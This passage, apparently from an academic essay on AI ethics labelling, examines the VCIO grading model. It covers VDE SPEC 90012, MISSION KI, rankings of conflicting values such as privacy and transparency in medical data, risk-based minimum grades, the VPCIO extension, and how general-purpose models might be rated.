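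By 2023 VDE had a different plan, which Hallensleben presented. A company would join an "AI Trust Alliance", sign a licence agreement and register its product. It would then either declare the product's compliance after an in-house evaluation or hire an approved certification body to audit it. Qualifying products could carry the label and would appear in a public database. The alliance was still "under construction", and the presentation included no requirement for an outside check of good grades.

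Under the specification, a supplier may also prove the grades for a component, and the company that builds the component into a product can use those grades without checking them again. This saves work, but a mistake by one supplier can end up in many products.

Corrêa and colleagues object that a label based on a VCIO score has no prerequisites and merely describes compliance. Energy labels work this way too, and people find them useful even on inefficient fridges. But EU law requires fridge sellers to show the label. If the AI label is voluntary, makers of products with poor grades can leave it off, and buyers will mostly see good grades. The AI Ethics Impact Group seems to have recognised this, since it asked the European Commission to prepare legislation giving its framework a status similar to the energy label's.

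### From the label to later standards

No company seems to have received the label so far. VDE announced a cooperation with French partners in October 2022, which produced a joint specification two years later. The Joint Specification V1.0 combines VDE SPEC 90012 with IEEE's certification scheme and the Positive AI framework, and grades systems on six principles (IEEE Standards Association, 2024). The 2024 announcement also invited industry and policymakers to help develop an "AI Trust label", so the label was still a plan four and a half years after the 2020 report.

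The partners passed the joint specification to an IEEE working group, which approved the first version of a draft standard on 22 April 2026. An assessor using the draft would give a system seven scores, one for each of the six principles and one for accountability. IEEE intends to base a rating service and a certification programme on the standard.

The model has had more practical use in Germany through MISSION KI, a federal initiative that ran from May 2023 to December 2025. It produced a voluntary quality standard for AI systems below the EU AI Act's high-risk threshold, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) lists PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS among its partners. The standard has its own VCIO tables, which draw on VDE SPEC 90012 and two other German catalogues.

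MISSION KI turns criteria into a result differently from the specification. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, assessors grade observables from A to D and combine the grades into a rating for each criterion. Each criterion must reach a minimum rating that depends on how much protection the use requires. If the need is high, only an A is enough. A product with a D for protecting personal data would fail wherever that need was high, however good its other grades were. This is close to what the AI Ethics Impact Group recommended in 2020, although the outcome is a pass or a fail rather than a set of letter grades.

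The result applies only to the version assessed, and it lapses if the company changes the system significantly, if the system's purpose changes, or if conditions change too much. Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no comparable rule for their grades, although a new version of a model can easily invalidate an old answer.

Companies carry out the MISSION KI assessment themselves, and outside validation is optional. VDE sells help with the assessment. Its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers a workshop, support throughout and a report that VDE and the customer write together. This may well improve the products, but it is not an independent audit. The OECD catalogue lists no use cases for the MISSION KI standard yet, and VDE still promotes VDE SPEC 90012 alongside it.

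*REBAR* (2026) adapts the model into a scoring scheme for autonomous systems, using measurements from tests and simulations as observables, such as whether the system detects a specific vehicle. This avoids the specification's heavy reliance on documents. The scheme can also produce scores for levels below the principles, so users can see which part of a system lowered the result.

### Whether two assessors would agree

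A label is useful for comparing products only if different assessors would give the same product the same grade. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes inter-rater reliability, or whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, as a measure of audit quality. The paper recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for studies of audit quality and make the results public.

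Neither the 2020 report nor the specification includes a test of whether different teams would grade the same product alike, and nobody seems to have published one for VCIO since. VDE could run one without much difficulty by giving several teams the same product and documents, having them grade it separately, and comparing their answers row by row. The teams would probably agree about the share of renewable energy and disagree more about whether a developer has "justified" the claim that a data set contains no personal data.

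The test should also cover the calculation, because two assessors who choose the same observable in every row could still put different letters on the label if one rounds 1.25 down and the other rounds it up.

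## Handling conflicts between values and differences of context

A company can raise one grade on the AI Ethics Label and lower another with the same decision. For example, publishing more of its training data makes it more transparent but may expose the people the data describe. An assessor can give transparency and privacy separate letter grades, but these don't show how much of one value is worth giving up for the other, so someone has to rank the values.

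According to the AI Ethics Impact Group, either a regulator or users can rank conflicting values. A regulator can set a ranking for a type of use, for example after negotiating with everyone affected. Users can follow their own preferences and demand more than the regulator's minimum. But ranking by preference is reasonable only where users bear the consequences themselves, and users of AI systems include organisations as well as consumers. If a hospital buying a diagnostic system ranks transparency above privacy, it gives up the privacy of patients who are not users but whose records the developer used for training.

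### Two ways to rank values

The group describes two strategies, drawing on Hubig and on what it calls the tradition of wisdom ethics. The bottom-up strategy starts from a particular urgent problem, meaning one that would make it difficult to act at all afterwards if left unsolved. The group refers to Aristotle's argument about equity: laws are general and so go wrong in some cases that the lawmaker did not foresee, and a fair judge then decides as the lawmaker would have done. An urgent problem can likewise justify violating a value that people should normally respect.

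The top-down strategy ranks some values higher because they affect what people can do beyond the present situation. Option values concern whether a choice keeps later choices open. For instance, an office that stores all its files in one supplier's format may be unable to switch suppliers later. Legacy values concern whether people can still judge their own decisions and the consequences. The group thinks technology threatens this ability where people find it hard to evaluate what they or the system decided. If privacy conflicts with reliability, option and legacy values determine the better solution, which is the one that leaves people more room to act and keeps them able to evaluate what they have done.

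### Open access to medical training data

The group doesn't work through an example, so suppose a developer has used the records of 100,000 patients to train a system that reads scans. Researchers want the developer to publish the records so anyone can check them for errors and bias. Removing the names would not reliably protect the patients, because others might identify them from the remaining details.

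Under the bottom-up strategy, the answer depends on what has gone wrong. If the system is missing tumours in one group of patients and nobody can find out why without the records, the problem is urgent enough to justify an exception to confidentiality. The exception should cover only investigators, because the public doesn't need the records. Urgency offers little guidance when nothing has gone wrong, or when both sides can claim it, for instance if patients are so afraid of exposure that they have stopped letting hospitals use their data.

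Option values count more clearly against publishing the records. Nobody can recall published copies, so patients would lose the ability to withdraw their data or restrict its use, which the group counts as part of privacy. A developer who keeps the records closed can still open them later. Complete secrecy has a drawback too, because hospitals may come to depend on a system that no outsider has been able to check. Legacy values also count against secrecy. Doctors who follow the system's advice can't judge their own decisions well if nobody can investigate what it learned from, but such an investigation doesn't require making the records public.

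The strategies therefore support giving qualified outsiders access, under conditions. This result is useful, but it doesn't settle which outsiders qualify or whether the developer should blur the records first. Blurring protects patients but can hide the errors researchers are looking for. The strategies also leave unclear whose options count. Patients in the data set want to be able to withdraw, while future patients want the chance of a better diagnosis. The group offers no way to compare these interests, and counting options would not help because some matter far more than others.

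### Conflicts settled in the observables

The people who write the observables settle some conflicts before they reach a regulator or a user. For the top grade on access to information, the 2020 transparency table requires developers to make the information available to everyone, while Hauschke and Hildebrandt require only restricted access to the data sets themselves.

These answers are compatible, because information about a data set is different from the data. The group's justice table is harder to reconcile with the specification. One question in the table is whether third parties can access "data/processes" for an evaluation, and the best answer is public access. The developer of the scan-reading system could therefore improve its justice grade by publishing patient records, but under the specification it would gain nothing by going beyond restricted access.

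The specification's answer fits the medical case better, but not completely, because it says researchers must be free to publish single database entries to illustrate their conclusions, even under a non-disclosure agreement. In a medical data set, an entry may be a patient's record.

A ranking built into the observables also applies to every product. A data set of weather readings contains nothing private, so its developer could open it to everyone without harming anyone, but would get no credit for doing so.

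Hauschke and Hildebrandt include one question about handling conflicts openly, on trade-offs between fairness and other aims such as performance or privacy. To get an A, developers must identify and document the trade-offs together with the target groups and marginalised groups, balance them with those groups or using their feedback, and give the groups access to a record of the process. This is a good way to involve people who are neither regulators nor users. But the question covers only conflicts that involve fairness, and not, for example, a choice between transparency and privacy.

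### Required grades and the risk matrix

The right ranking of values also depends on how a system is used. The AI Ethics Impact Group suggests that privacy and fairness matter more in the justice sector than in industrial production, and that reliability could be the most important value in medicine. The group still wants assessors to grade a system independently of its use. In its example, a system that estimates convicted criminals' risk of reoffending gets the same grades whether it helps a court in parole hearings or helps plan a convict's reintegration after release, but the two uses require different grades.

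To set those requirements, regulators would place each use on a risk matrix, which Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig proposed in 2019. One axis is the intensity of potential harm, including harm to fundamental rights, the number of people affected and the effects on society as a whole. The other is people's dependence on the decision. They are more dependent if no human checks the output, if they can't switch to another system, or if they can't challenge the result. The matrix has five classes:

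| Class | What the group recommends |
|---|---|
| 0 | No rating. The group expects most AI systems to be in this class. |
| 1 | An interface for analysing the system from outside, and an explanation of its role in the decision process |
| 2 | Full disclosure of the input data to an audience chosen by the regulator, and a way to verify claims about quality |
| 3 | Only decisions that humans can understand, with information that experts can verify in a reasonable time |
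| 4 | A ban, for example on autonomous weapons |

Regulators could add minimum grades, such as a B for every value in class 2. They could also apply a ranking of values by setting higher minimums for some than for others. For a medical use, a regulator that put privacy first might require an A for privacy but accept a C for transparency.

How much protection a minimum grade offers depends on how assessors combine the answers. The specification averages them, so a product with no protection against attacks can still get a B for reliability and could pass the test for class 2.

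### Principles and pass marks in the VPCIO model

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argue that a system's use should also affect how assessors combine its grades. Hillerbrand co-wrote the 2020 report and helped develop the original model.

Their most visible change is to add a level of principles between values and criteria. They define a value as a desirable state and a principle as a rule about how to act. For example, a principle of awareness of misuse leads to the criterion that developers should avoid misuse. They added principles mainly because they consider values too vague to guide a developer's actions. They also point out that AI ethics guidelines consist largely of principles, and that many of these, such as respect for autonomy, appear in several documents.

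The VPCIO model has three values: well-being, justice and understanding. Transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability, which are values in the specification, become principles. A principle can serve more than one value, so transparency belongs to both understanding and justice.

The new level gives developers clearer guidance, but it doesn't help them rank values. In the medical case, both sides could now appeal to justice, because privacy also comes under it. A label with one letter for each of the three values might hide the conflict, since a good grade for transparency could offset a poor one for privacy within the grade for justice. To avoid this, the label would have to show the principles as well.

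The more important change Martin and colleagues propose is to negative anchor indicators. They want the pass mark, which the specification fixes at F, to depend on how the system is used. They also want the use to determine whether failing the criterion means failing the value as well.

The researchers illustrate the pass mark with the robot that goes into radiological hazards first so that emergency workers don't have to. In a fictional assessment, the robot gets a D for protection against attacks. They argue that a robot used for public safety needs at least a C on this question, so the criterion fails and gets a D. If the grades above that level are averaged as usual, the principle of reliability still gets a C, the broader principle of preventing harm gets a B, and so does well-being. If the failure is passed up to the higher levels, all three get a D.

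Whether a failing grade for non-discrimination should carry over to the grade for justice depends on what is at stake. The researchers argue that it should when the robot is much worse at detecting people of colour, because a missed person may die. They compare the robot with a face-swapping tool that produces worse pictures when one face belongs to a person of colour and the other to a white person. If this failure also carried over, the tool would fail on justice, which could lead to advice against buying it or even a ban. The researchers suggest that this might be too harsh for private entertainment, where uneven quality has no significant effect on society. An assessor could instead average the failing grade with the others, as long as the label or report disclosed the low grade for non-discrimination.

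The stakes do differ, but the comparison depends on people using the tool as its maker intends. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could swap faces without consent and pass the pictures off as genuine. A stricter rule for spreading failures also can't help if the table misses the failure, as the specification's fairness questions could miss the robot's detection gap.

Requirements can also differ between people affected by the same system. The robot's operator has to interpret a possible detection, while a person in the danger zone mainly needs to know what the robot is for. The researchers reject separate ratings for each group as impractical. They propose either using the lowest grade or writing separate observables. Separate observables seem better, because a single low grade wouldn't show whether the operator or the person in danger lacked information.

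### Should grades vary with use?

A defender of the 2020 approach can reply that grades are harder to compare if they vary with use. Suppose the robot and the face-swapping tool get the same answers to every question about justice, including one failure. If the failure spreads only for the robot, the two products get different grades, and a buyer can't tell whether the difference comes from the products or the rules. Comparisons between two rescue robots would still work, but a developer selling one system for several uses would need several labels. Someone would also have to set the pass marks for each use. Martin and colleagues assume that another body would do this but don't say which.

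Regulators could get most of the benefit by keeping one fixed set of grades and requiring certain minimums on individual questions as well as on values. A rescue robot would then need at least a C for protection against attacks, whatever its grade for reliability, while a face-swapping tool might not. This would work only if companies published their answers to each question, because regulators couldn't check those answers from the label.

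The German MISSION KI standard already works somewhat like this, though at the level of criteria. Companies first describe the use and carry out what VDE calls a protection needs analysis to determine which requirements to focus on. The OECD's *MISSION KI* entry gives the example of software that optimises power distribution. Non-discrimination matters little there because the software decides on technical grounds, but transparency matters more because operators and authorities have to be able to check why power went where it did. Companies can leave out some values under defined conditions, but they always have to assess reliability.

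The original model also separates grades from use less completely than it seems to. Hauschke and Hildebrandt ask whether the quality and quantity of the data fit the system's intended purpose, and they let assessors skip some questions that don't apply to the intended use. In the group's example, data on people at parole hearings might not be suitable for planning support after release. An assessor might then have to give the same system different grades for the two uses.

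### General-purpose models

This problem is greater for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, because it has no single intended use. In 2020, the AI Ethics Impact Group described a recommendation algorithm that could select clothing adverts, select job adverts or determine access to medical treatments, but the group expected developers to use different training data for each. By contrast, companies can build all these services on the same trained general-purpose model.

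Recent work on auditing favours rating the service rather than the underlying model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses licensed expert bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. It recommends that they evaluate a defined service or decision process, and that their findings not be applied to a whole model family or brand. For example, if an employer uses one model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, only the screening may need independent evaluation. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) similarly adopts an international standard's view that the relevance of each aspect of trustworthiness depends partly on the application.

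A general-purpose model is hard to rate completely under VCIO before anyone has chosen a use for it, because an assessor could not say much about whether the developer had identified the people affected, tested the handover to a human operator or defined the conditions in which the system should work. But many other questions don't depend on the use, such as those about renewable energy, the working conditions of data labellers and the documentation of training data.

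The specification's rule for components offers a practical way to divide the work. The model's developer could prove the grades that don't depend on how the model is used, and the employer's software supplier could adopt them for its screening tool. The supplier would then have to answer the questions about fairness and human oversight for the tool itself.
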